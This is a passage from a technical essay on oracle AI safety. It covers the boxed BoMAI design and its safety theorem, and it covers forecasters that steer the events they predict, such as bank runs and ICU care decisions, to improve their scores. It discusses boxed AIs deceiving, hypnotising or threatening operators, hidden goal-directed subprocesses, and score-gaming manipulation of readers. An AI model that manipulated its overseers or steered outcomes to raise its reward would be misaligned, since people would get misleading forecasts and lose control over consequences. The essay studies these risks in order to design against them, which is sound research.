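$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

the total reward that ν̂ predicts for the m steps of that episode. The sum stops at the end of the episode, so nothing that happens later can make one plan better than another.

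A machine that always follows its best guess may never discover what it is missing. In some episodes, BoMAI therefore lets a human mentor, a different person from the operator, choose every action. The probability of this, capped at 1, is proportional to the expected information gain, which measures how much BoMAI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to change. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the design, Cohen explained that he hadn't let the machine explore by itself because a sufficiently curious machine would have to try killing everyone to check whether that earned a high reward.

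The probability p that the mentor takes over an episode gradually falls toward zero. In each episode, BoMAI expects to gain information of at least p times an amount proportional to p, or p² up to a constant factor. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite. If p stayed at 10%, the sum would grow by 0.01 every episode without limit, so p must eventually fall below 10%, and below any other fixed level above zero.

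Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because it would learn everything that can be learned from its observations, but they don't prove this.

### What the operator types and what the computer stores

Cohen and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the simple argument for the room. The machine might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator types. It could then have a reason to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the machine has seen. More observations of the same kind won't distinguish them, so only the machine's prior can favor one over the other.

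Cohen and colleagues designed a prior that gives less weight to world-models that use more memory during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, that works in two phases. During an episode, it predicts observations and rewards using only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but can't output predictions. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1.

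If the reward is what the operator types, a model only has to track the room during an episode. It can treat the outside world as frozen and update it afterwards. If the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving, the model has to work out those later events before it can predict the reward, which means fitting part of the outside world into its limited memory. With β = 0.5, each extra memory cell halves a model's prior weight, so ten extra cells divide it by 1,024.

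A program can also store information in its internal states, which the 2019 prior did not count as memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore counts a model's space as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is its number of states. Doubling the number of states adds about as much storage as one more memory cell.

### The theorem and what it assumes

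Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that doesn't depend on any outside event caused by the current episode's actions. A machine that plans with such a model sees no benefit in changing the outside world. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big) = 1.$$

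Designers can make β small enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the machine always plans with a benign model from some episode i₀ onwards.

The proof assumes that any model that is accurate but not benign needs more space than the true model. The chosen model eventually predicts very accurately what will happen under the machine's own behaviour, and if β is small, it probably ends up using no more space than the true model. When both hold, the chosen model must be benign.

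The accuracy result requires the true world to be among the models the machine considers. The result about matching the mentor also requires the mentor's true way of acting to be among the possibilities it considers. Designers could ensure this by including every computable possibility, but the machine would then have to simulate the entire world alongside countless alternatives. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody could run such a machine. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. The simple argument about incentives relies on the room keeping information in until the episode ends.

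The most questionable assumption is that accurate models that aren't benign always need more space. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of AI agents for ten simple control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 to 24 units for the three simplest tasks to 400 and 1,600 for the two most complex. But those last two tasks have the same number of variables, so that number can't explain the fourfold difference in width. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't test whether adding an outside world to a model of a room takes more memory. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

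In the online discussion, Joe Collman questioned an earlier version of this assumption, which concerned computing time instead of memory. To predict an operator's rewards, a model has to understand the operator's mind, and simulating what the operator does after leaving might help. A model that runs this simulation to predict rewards has already done much of the computation that a dangerous model needs. Cohen replied that the assumption holds as long as the simulation is less than perfectly useful, because a model that needs less computing time then exists.

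That reply also works for memory, but barely. If the benign model uses only one fewer memory cell, the dangerous model's weight falls only by a factor of β, and some other advantage in the prior could make up for this unless β is very small.

Making β very small slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, the two are otherwise equally likely at the start, and the accurate model assigns twice as much probability to what happens in each episode. With β = 0.5, the accurate model catches up after 1,000 episodes. With β = 0.01, it needs about 6,600. Until then the machine plans with the crude model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the crude model is benign.

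The theorem also doesn't establish when i₀ arrives, and one bad episode before then might do the harm the box is meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the machine should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover the order in which a machine learns things.

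### Convincing answers and correct ones

An operator in the sealed room can't run an outside experiment or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. On questions that require either, the machine is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct, so the room is a poor place to ask for forecasts. A low-bandwidth oracle that picks shares is rewarded a week later, so it gains from being right but also from moving the market. A machine in the sealed room has no incentive to move the market, but it also has no incentive to predict it correctly.

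In return, the sealed room lets the operator take away whole pages of new ideas. The machine in the room could write a new research proposal itself, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle can only pick which of 32 proposals written by others to fund.

Cohen and colleagues accept that the machine might deceive its operator, but argue that people could deal with this by trial and error. If a proposal is wrong, a better-informed team can evaluate the next one, then ask the machine in a new episode for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. Wei Dai objected that the machine would also optimise this criticism to sound convincing, so the team would have to ask for a criticism of the criticism and so on, working by hand through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. They can abandon a drug that fails in the laboratory, but Cohen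 said he would also ask the machine how to build a safe AI without these restrictions, and people might discover a mistake in that answer only after building the AI.

Christiano objected that someone whose AI adviser gives answers that merely look good will soon fall behind anyone whose adviser gives good ones.

Ending the machine's reward when the operator leaves the room can also distort its answers. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", saying so makes the operator leave and the machine loses the rest of its reward, so it gets more reward by saying "no". Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room but would still not reward the machine for being right.

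The 2021 paper offers two variations meant to produce correct answers. In one, two machines in the room debate a yes-or-no question. One machine wins if the operator decides on "yes" and the other wins if it's "no", so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

The other variation replaces the operator's reward with a test of what the operator has learned. After reading the machine's text, the operator states a probability c that some event will happen. The machine's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't, and the machine tries to maximise its expected score. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22 if the event happens, but lowers it to −1.61 if it doesn't. The machine learns how events turn out from a record, and its designers have it predict that record as though its actions couldn't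 affect it. It therefore calculates no gain in its score from changing the events.

But such a machine might not answer the question. In the online discussion of an earlier version, Cohen imagined asking how to cure cancer and getting a lesson in economics, because the operator knew even less about economics. He thought choosing test events related to the question might help.

### Harm that the machine has no reason to cause

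The safety theorem is about the machine's incentives, but an answer can do harm without benefiting the machine. Dai thought that a machine seeking high rewards might convince its operator that it deserved them by changing the operator's worldview, or might give answers that felt extremely insightful. The operator might then leave and spread these ideas. If episodes and answers were long enough, Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that the machine's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like this. He was less worried about the operator taking over the world than about bad but very persuasive ideas doing lasting damage to humanity's future.

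Cohen replied that surprising outcomes usually happen only when something pushes towards them. The machine would be trying to please the operator, and would have no reason to give the operator the skills to cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to expect less harm than from a machine whose goal is to cause harm. The argument is weaker for ideas that spread by themselves, since an idea that captivates the operator may captivate others for the same reason.

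Cohen also suggested dividing the room in half, with a second operator who watches for signs of hypnosis and can do nothing except end the episode. If that failed, people could improve the setup and try again. Dai pointed out that each retry after fixing one form of manipulation gives the machine another chance to find a form that causes a catastrophe. Stopping after the first failure would be safer, but people would then have to abandon the design.

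The machine might also threaten to damage the outside world unless it gets high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this a more serious worry than deception, but still think it unlikely to be extremely dangerous. The machine can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an operator who has just learned of a promising cancer treatment from the machine would find that hard.

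A low-bandwidth oracle is less exposed to these problems because a choice among 32 permitted answers can't convey a new philosophy or a detailed threat. The sealed room places no comparable limit on what the operator remembers.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Both designs rely on the system having no goals beyond the current episode. BoMAI's planner has none by construction. A trained network might have them, a possibility Hubinger raised for counterfactual oracles, and could pursue them through the operator or a long series of five-bit answers. Cohen recognised that practical approximations of BoMAI might contain "optimization daemons", parts of a system that pursue their own goals, and said researchers would have to check each approximation for them.

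Dai and Christiano argued that even the ideal version of BoMAI might be vulnerable, because its most probable world-model might contain a simulation of intelligent beings who predict BoMAI's observations accurately for a long time, then change a prediction to influence the real world. Christiano noted that each false prediction would reduce the model's weight, so this could happen only a finite number of times. That limit is enough for a theorem about the distant future, but it doesn't protect people during the earlier episodes. While discussing a related problem with the prior he was using at the time, Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that goal-directed models like these would dominate that prior. He called this chance very high, conceded the point, and later replaced the prior.

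## A forecaster rewarded for accuracy while its forecasts are public

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the machine in the sealed room receives its reward before its reader can act outside. Suppose a boxed oracle has neither precaution. It publishes the probability of a yes-or-no event, people read the forecast and react, and the designers then score the forecast against the outcome. The worst case, which ordinary training may or may not produce, is a forecaster with knowledge of the reaction function f that outputs whichever forecast has the best expected score.

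### The reward for a predictable world

If the forecaster announces p, the event happens with probability f(p). The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected error is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = p^2 - 2p\,f(p) + f(p).$$

Adding and subtracting f(p)² splits this into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2] = (p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

The forecaster's expected squared error has two parts. The first is inaccuracy, which is zero at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the event's probability after people have read it. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If readers don't react, the forecaster can't change the second part, so it does best by reporting its true estimate. If they do react, it can reduce the second part by pushing the event's probability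 towards 0 or 1, and it will accept some inaccuracy to do so.

If a bank's chance of a run is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, where p is the public forecast, the only correct forecast is 0.4, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. But the expected error for any forecast is 0.5p² − 0.35p + 0.3, which is lowest at p = 0.35. Publishing that forecast makes the true chance 0.3875. The forecast's inaccuracy adds 0.0014 to the expected error, but the lower chance of a run makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the error by 0.0027, for a total of 0.23875.

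At a second bank, readers respond twice as strongly, so f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The correct public forecast is still 0.4, but the expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at a forecast of 0. The forecaster therefore announces that a run is impossible when the true chance of one is 0.2. Compared with forecasting 0.4, this inaccuracy adds 0.04 to its expected error, but the part due to the event's uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

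Doubling the readers' response moved the best report eight times as far from the fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives a formula that explains why. If f is a straight line with slope α and fixed point p*, and α is below one half, the best report under squared error is

$$p = p^* - \frac{\alpha\,(1-2p^*)}{2-4\alpha},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The denominator shrinks to zero as the slope approaches one half, so the report runs off to an extreme. At steeper slopes the best report is always 0 or 1. With the fixed point held at 0.4, the results are:

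| Slope of f | Best-scoring report | True chance after it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

The last column is the most worrying because the forecaster's score improves as readers respond more strongly to its forecasts. The forecaster would therefore gain from a more trusting public as well as from a well-chosen forecast.

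The distortion prevents bank runs in these examples only by luck. If the second bank's fixed point were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the forecaster would predict a run with certainty, which would raise the chance of a run to 0.8. Chan also considers readers who react against confident forecasts, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The distortion then reverses, and the forecaster understates the chance of likely events and overstates the chance of unlikely ones.

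### A bank run that scores well

A reaction function from Oesterheld and colleagues has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.24 at the middle one and 0.09 at each of the other two, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail.

The forecaster doesn't have to stay at a fixed point, though. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 0.946 and the expected error is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A forecaster that optimizes only its score would therefore make this announcement, and so make a run very likely.

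Oesterheld and colleagues prove that asking only questions with a single fixed point isn't enough to avoid this. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no effect on the outcome. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function that has no other fixed point and under which some other report scores better than the fixed point.

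The construction starts from a world where every forecast comes true, so all forecasts are equally honest but an extreme one scores best. It then pulls the true chance slightly towards a chosen fixed point. If the true chance after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, only a forecast of 0.4 is exactly correct. But a forecast of 0 makes the true chance 0.04, so it is nearly correct, and its expected squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast.

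That forecast is 4 percentage points from the truth and 40 points from the fixed point. Anyone checking its accuracy would find little wrong, even though the forecast has changed the chance of the event by a factor of ten.

### Limited influence as a number

Oesterheld and colleagues also ask how inaccurate the best-scoring report can be, and the answer depends on how much influence the forecaster has. They measure influence by the Lipschitz constant of f, written L_f. This is the smallest number for which

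$$|f(p)-f(p')| \le L_f\,|p-p'|$$

for every pair of forecasts. For a straight line, it is the steepness. In the example with the depositors, each extra point on the forecast raised the share who withdrew by 0.6 points, and each extra point of withdrawals raised the chance of a run by 0.75 points, so L_f was 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. It combines how strongly readers react with how much their reactions matter. If the outcome jumps at some threshold, as with the central bank's emergency lending program, no finite L_f exists.

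The other ingredient is the scoring rule. Any smooth proper rule has the same form as the counterfactual oracle's, which gives a report p an expected score of

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(q-p)$$

when the true chance is q, where G is a convex function. G(p) is the expected score of a correct forecast of p. Here the true chance is f(p). Setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives the condition for the best report, provided it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

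$$p - f(p) = \frac{f'(p)\,G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

On the right, f′ is the forecaster's influence at p. G′ is its incentive to use that influence, measured by how much its score would change if the event became slightly likelier. G″ discourages misreporting because it controls how fast the score falls as a report departs from the truth. A fixed point can satisfy this condition only if f′ or G′ is exactly zero there, which would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this almost never happens if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

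Taking the largest possible influence and temptation and the smallest possible deterrent gives their bound:

$$|p-f(p)| \le \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}.$$

L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is G's smallest curvature. The proof covers any number of outcomes, with the distance between two lists of probabilities replacing the simple difference in the bound.

For squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which has a slope of at most 1 and a curvature of 2, so the inaccuracy is at most L_f/2. This bound is 12.5 points at the first bank, where the actual gap was 3.75, and 25 points at the second, where it was 20. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, has a tighter bound of about 0.22 L_f. Its penalty for false certainty is also unlimited, so the forecaster at the second bank would report about 0.18 rather than 0, and the true chance would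 be about 0.29.

If L_f is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report lies within L_f L_G / ((1 − L_f)γ) of it. As L_f approaches 1, this bound grows too large to be useful, as the example with a slope of 0.9 suggests.

The bound is reassuring for many ordinary forecasts. If L_f is 0.02, squared error produces an inaccuracy of at most one percentage point. Choosing one forecast over another can change the chance of the event by at most 0.02, since no two forecasts can differ by more than 1. But someone has to establish that L_f is this small, and it depends on readers, who may respond more strongly as they come to trust the oracle. L_f also compares only one published forecast with another, so it leaves out the effect of publishing a forecast at all, which may be large even when the number in it hardly matters.

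### Scoring rules that nearly restore honesty

For a given L_f, designers could try to reduce the bound by choosing a scoring rule that makes G′ small compared with G″ everywhere. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't help, because the incentive to give an inaccurate forecast and the penalty for doing so both grow tenfold.

An exponential function does this for yes-or-no questions. If G(p) = e^{Kp}, the ratio of G′ to G″ is 1/K at every p, so the inaccuracy is at most L_f/K. Designers who know L_f can choose K large enough to make this bound as small as they need. With K = 50, the forecaster at the second bank reports 0.42 when the true chance is 0.41, a much smaller error than reporting 0 when the true chance is 0.2.

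The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as it does near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model trained this way might forecast much worse near one half, and that nobody would sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in the other. They also prove that every rule guaranteeing a small error has this problem, and that the variation in stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

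There is another drawback, which seems to me at least as serious for safety.

The exponential score rises with p, so the forecaster always does better when the event is more likely. On the three-way bank-run function, it would announce about 0.93, and the chance of a run would become about 0.92. A mirror-image rule would lead it to the fixed point near 0.1. Designers who know which outcome they fear can pick the version that favors the other one, but they would have to do this for every question. The oracle would also always have an incentive to make one outcome more likely.

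Even this partial remedy fails with three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given L_f, no proper scoring rule can then make the guaranteed error arbitrarily small. Their proof is geometric. Forecasts for a yes-or-no event lie on a line, so a forecaster can only report too high or too low, and the exponential rule deters both. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, on which one can draw contour lines joining forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were correct.

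A forecaster can now misreport sideways, along a contour. The penalty depends on how sharply the contour bends, and a contour around a sizeable region can't bend sharply everywhere. Where it is fairly straight, the penalty is small. The forecaster gains if readers react to the misreport in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, towards outcomes that are easier to score well on. For example, it might exaggerate the chance that a rival will buy the bank and understate the chance that the bank survives alone, because talk of a takeover changes the chance of collapse.

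The proof's lower bound on the error is small, about 0.013 times L_f when L_f is small, but nobody has shown that a practical scoring rule comes close to it.

### Paying a salary and auditing the forecasts

Chan suggests a different remedy: penalizing the forecaster if an audit finds that it has misreported. Suppose the expected penalty is k times the squared distance between the report and the fixed point. At the second bank, k = 0.5 moves the best report from 0 to 0.3, and k = 5 moves it to 0.39. No finite k makes it exactly 0.4 as long as the forecaster also earns a proper score. The solution is to replace the score with a fixed reward and rely on the audits alone.

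This only works if the auditors can recognise a misreport, but Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability. Auditors who already knew the right answer would have little need for the oracle. It is also unclear what would count as a salary or a fine for an AI system.

Chan's standard of honesty also depends on how readers react. When readers move towards the forecast, Chan counts the fixed point as honest, meaning the forecast that is still correct after readers have reacted to it. When they react against confident forecasts, Chan instead counts the probability the event had before the forecast was announced. In the second model, announcing 0.9 for an event that began at 0.9 reduces its chance to 0.644, so a forecaster that passed every audit would mislead its readers badly.

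### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to see how inaccurate the best-scoring forecasts could be. For yes-or-no events whose probability depends linearly on the forecast, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and looked for the largest inaccuracy at each slope. The largest inaccuracy matched the theoretical bound up to a slope of 0.5, then fell at steeper slopes because almost any forecast comes close to fulfilling itself there.

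They also generated 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and the search for the best report finished in time for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Half the errors were above 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.152.

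The correlation between these errors and the strength of the influence was 0.31, lower than one might expect. Errors were larger when the fixed point was further from an even spread over the five outcomes, and this correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.41.

The simulations are toy models in which people respond strongly to forecasts. The reported figures imply that L_f averaged about 0.56, and few real forecasts move events that much. The simulations are a reasonable guide to forecasts that can influence their own outcome, such as those of a bank run or a currency crisis, but a poor guide to forecasts of next month's rainfall.

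### Learning without counting one's own influence

So far the forecaster has been looking for a performatively optimal prediction, the one that scores best when its effect on the outcome is counted. It could instead look for a performatively stable prediction, one that scores best when the probabilities it produces are held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. They compare the two ideas to versions of a game in which one player chooses the report and another chooses the true probability. If both choose at once, the result is a fixed point, but if the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, it steers the probability to improve its score.

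Which one a system ends up at can depend on how it learns, even if the scoring rule is the same. One method adjusts the forecast towards each observed outcome, treating the outcome as given. At the second bank, the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p = 0.2 − 0.5p, which is zero only at 0.4, so the forecast settles there. Another method tries different forecasts and keeps the one with the best average score. This method favours 0 over 0.4 because 0 scores better on average. Many reinforcement learning methods work this way.

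Repeated retraining belongs with the first method, since it fits each new forecast to the results of the last one. It reliably converges if L_f is below 1. But the designers can reintroduce steering by trying many training set-ups and keeping the one with the best total score while its forecasts were public. This selects for influence, even if every set-up treats outcomes as given.

No-regret learning offers a similar guarantee under some definitions of regret. A forecaster's regret is the amount by which a rival would have outscored it. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the rival is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions caused. At the second bank, a forecaster that announces 0 every day has an average error of 0.2. A rival that announced 0.2 on the same days would have an average error of 0.16, so the forecaster's regret is 0.04 a day. If the forecaster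 announces 0.4, no rival can beat it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, average regret disappears exactly when average inaccuracy does.

The other version of regret scores the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. A forecaster that honestly announces 0.4 has an error of 0.24, while a rival that announced 0 would have had an error of 0.2. The honest forecaster therefore has a regret of 0.04 a day, and to eliminate it, the forecaster has to learn to steer outcomes with its forecasts.

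Prediction markets reduce the incentive by dividing influence among many traders. In a simplified market whose public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, Oesterheld and colleagues show that each trader's inaccuracy is at most its weight times the earlier bound. With ten equal traders at the second bank, the market settles at about 0.389 and the true chance is about 0.394. But with one dominant trader, the public forecast can be badly wrong even though every small trader reports accurately. Ten copies of the same AI might also behave like one large trader if each expected the others to shade their reports in the same way.

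### Strong influence and sudden jumps

Most of these convergence results require a forecast's influence to be weak or to vary smoothly, and real institutions often break that condition. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. In an extreme case, an event always happens after a forecast of 0.5 or less and never happens after a higher one. A forecaster that retrains on the latest result will then alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

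*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that forecasters can handle such cases by randomising. They run a learning method for many rounds, then pick at random from all the models it produced. Any method works if its average regret against the best single model shrinks to zero. The mixture is stable on average, however strongly predictions affect events. For a single forecast under squared error, one standard method leaves an expected gap of at most about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

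In the extreme case, a forecaster that retrains on all past results instead of only the latest announces 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the same events. This is enough for stability, but it gives readers very little, because each announcement leaves the event either certain or impossible while the forecast is about 0.5. The rival in this theorem has to give the same forecast throughout, whereas the rival in Oesterheld and colleagues' work knows the true chance each day. The newer theorem therefore covers far more situations but guarantees much less honesty in each.

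Finding a stable model without randomising can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard even when influence is just past the point where retraining stops being reliable. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding the fixed points guaranteed by Brouwer's theorem, and computer scientists know of no fast general method for solving them. This matters for models with many adjustable quantities, but a single yes-or-no forecast with a continuous reaction function f is easy, because a forecaster that knows f can keep halving the range that must contain the fixed point.

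Forecasters usually don't know f and have to learn it from the people they can observe. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what happens when those people react differently from everyone else. In the worst case, the observed sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them false. A bank forecast that looked accurate in a trial with a few thousand customers could then fail when a newspaper printed it. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so a forecaster with more influence will find it harder to learn how accurate it will be.

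Much of this research has a different aim from oracle safety. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. By that standard, a forecaster that improves its score by making people more predictable may count as a success.

### Correct forecasts of bad outcomes

A forecaster that always reports a fixed point gives people numbers they can rely on, and doesn't choose the number to improve its score. It may still report 0.9 for the bank run because its first guess was high, and that forecast can ruin the bank just as thoroughly as if the forecaster had chosen it deliberately.

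The problem wouldn't show up in the record of past forecasts. Perdomo notes that when predictions pass every such test, an observer could easily conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence. If runs follow 90% of the forecasts of 0.9, the forecaster looks well calibrated, whether it foresaw the runs or caused them. To tell the difference, somebody has to withhold some forecasts and see what happens, as in an erasure.

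Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could restrict such a forecaster to cases with a single fixed point that is desirable. But checking this requires knowing the reaction function, and the single fixed point may be worse than publishing no forecast. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing any forecast p alarms depositors and makes the chance f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p. The only correct public forecast is then 0.9. Even a false forecast of zero risk would raise the chance of a run to 0.45, so the forecaster's owners can best help the bank by not publishing.

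## A predictor trained only on the past, and what it does once people read it

The forecaster that steers its readers to improve its score was a worst case, because it could already predict their reactions. Developers seldom build such a system on purpose. They usually collect questions with known answers, have a model predict those answers, and adjust it to reduce its errors. It is much less clear whether this training would produce an oracle that steers its readers.

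### What training on the past rewards

In his post on counterfactual oracles, Dai argued that it wouldn't, as long as the oracle has no causal influence on the correct answers. If only an automatic scorer sees a prediction during training, the model can't raise its score by influencing readers, because there are none. Questions about the past meet Dai's condition without any erasures, since last year's bank runs happened before the model predicted them.

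If people do read a forecast p, the slope of its expected squared error is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,\mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2] = 2\,(p-f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1-2p).$$

The first term moves the forecast towards the true chance, and the second rewards steering the outcome. Supervised learning, which adjusts a model towards known answers, calculates only the first term because it treats each answer as fixed. On past questions the second term is zero, because the forecast can't change the outcome. Training on the past is therefore a simple case of consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of releasing a prediction.

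Dai retreated from this view when Turner and Christiano pointed out that a secure scorer doesn't determine what goal the trained model has. The discussion then turned to whether training could produce a model that gives up accuracy on one question to do better on later ones. A commenter named Ofer described a learning rule that would produce such a model. After each episode, the rule keeps the model if it succeeded and scrambles its parameters if it failed. The rule preserves only models that keep succeeding, so after enough episodes one would expect a model whose behaviour also helps it succeed in future episodes, even though the rule checks only the current one.

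Dai replied that gradient descent changes the model in whatever direction lowers its error on the current question, so it should push against any tendency to accept a worse score now for better ones later. Ofer agreed, but thought the worry still applied to evolutionary methods. Christiano added that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise roughly within episodes.

Hubinger was less reassured. Reinforcement learning systems often weight later rewards within an episode slightly less than earlier ones, and he thought a model would naturally generalise by applying the same weighting after the episode ends. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning needn't have steps within an episode, so it would have no such weighting to extend. That seems right for a model that answers in one go, but it is less reassuring for newer forecasting systems, which search the web in several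 steps before answering.

### Several models that fit the same past

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, considers what happens after training. Past data contain no case in which the model's own prediction affected the outcome, so we can't tell from them which of several rules the model has learned. It might predict the real world, including the effects of its forecast. It might predict the world as it would be without that forecast. Or it might predict a world in which people consult an oracle that it doesn't recognise as itself.

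These rules give different answers for the bank whose chance of a run is f(p) = 0.125 + 0.45p once people read the forecast p. Suppose a model follows the last rule with a hypothetical simpler oracle that always announces 0.5.

| What the model reports | Forecast | True chance once published |
|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody sees a forecast | 0.125 | 0.181 |
| The chance if a simpler oracle announces 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.283 |
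| A forecast that is correct once published | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| The forecast with the best expected score | 0 | 0.125 |

The models in the last two rows both predict the real world, but only the one in the last row steers. All four models would make the same forecasts about past banks, so their training errors would be identical, and more past data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They think such a predictor would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely.

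They do give a reason to expect honest reporting rather than score-seeking. Both kinds of model have to estimate the probabilities, but a score-seeking model must also calculate which report would score best. During training the honest report always scores best, so the extra calculation is wasted, and training may favour the simpler, honest model. This is a fair argument against the last row of the table. It doesn't help much with the other three rows, and an honest model may still need a way to choose among several correct forecasts.

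Training on past data also doesn't determine how a model answering one question will treat the others. A model that maximises its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. On a fixed list of past questions, both answer each one as accurately as they can. A model that tries to be right in hindsight might also help an earlier forecast come true, but it has no chance to do so on a list of past questions. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce models that consider each question separately, though nobody can yet check this reliably.

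### Four routes to influence-seeking

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

- The model might search, comparing possible forecasts internally and choosing the one with the best expected score.
- Some pressure besides gradient descent might select for steering, such as competition between companies.
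- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it can affect outcomes.
- Developers might build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients, in which case the reassuring calculation above wouldn't apply.

One of Hudson's examples shows how much harm the first two could do. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that searches for the best score will report exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the unit withholds the care, and 90% of these patients will die.

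A predictor that learned from records made before the rule existed would instead report 90%. The patients would then get extra care, and only 20% would die. This predictor's expected squared error would be 0.65, compared with 0.13 for the one whose predictions lead the hospital to withhold care. A hospital that tried both and kept the more accurate one would therefore keep the one that leads to more deaths, even if gradient descent had never rewarded steering.

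Hudson also trained small networks in a toy simulation that deliberately rewarded steering. The networks learned to push a simulated decision maker towards actions whose results were easier to predict, and training them on historical data beforehand made no major difference. So training a model on past data first may not prevent it from learning to steer if later training rewards steering.

### The experiments on hidden incentives

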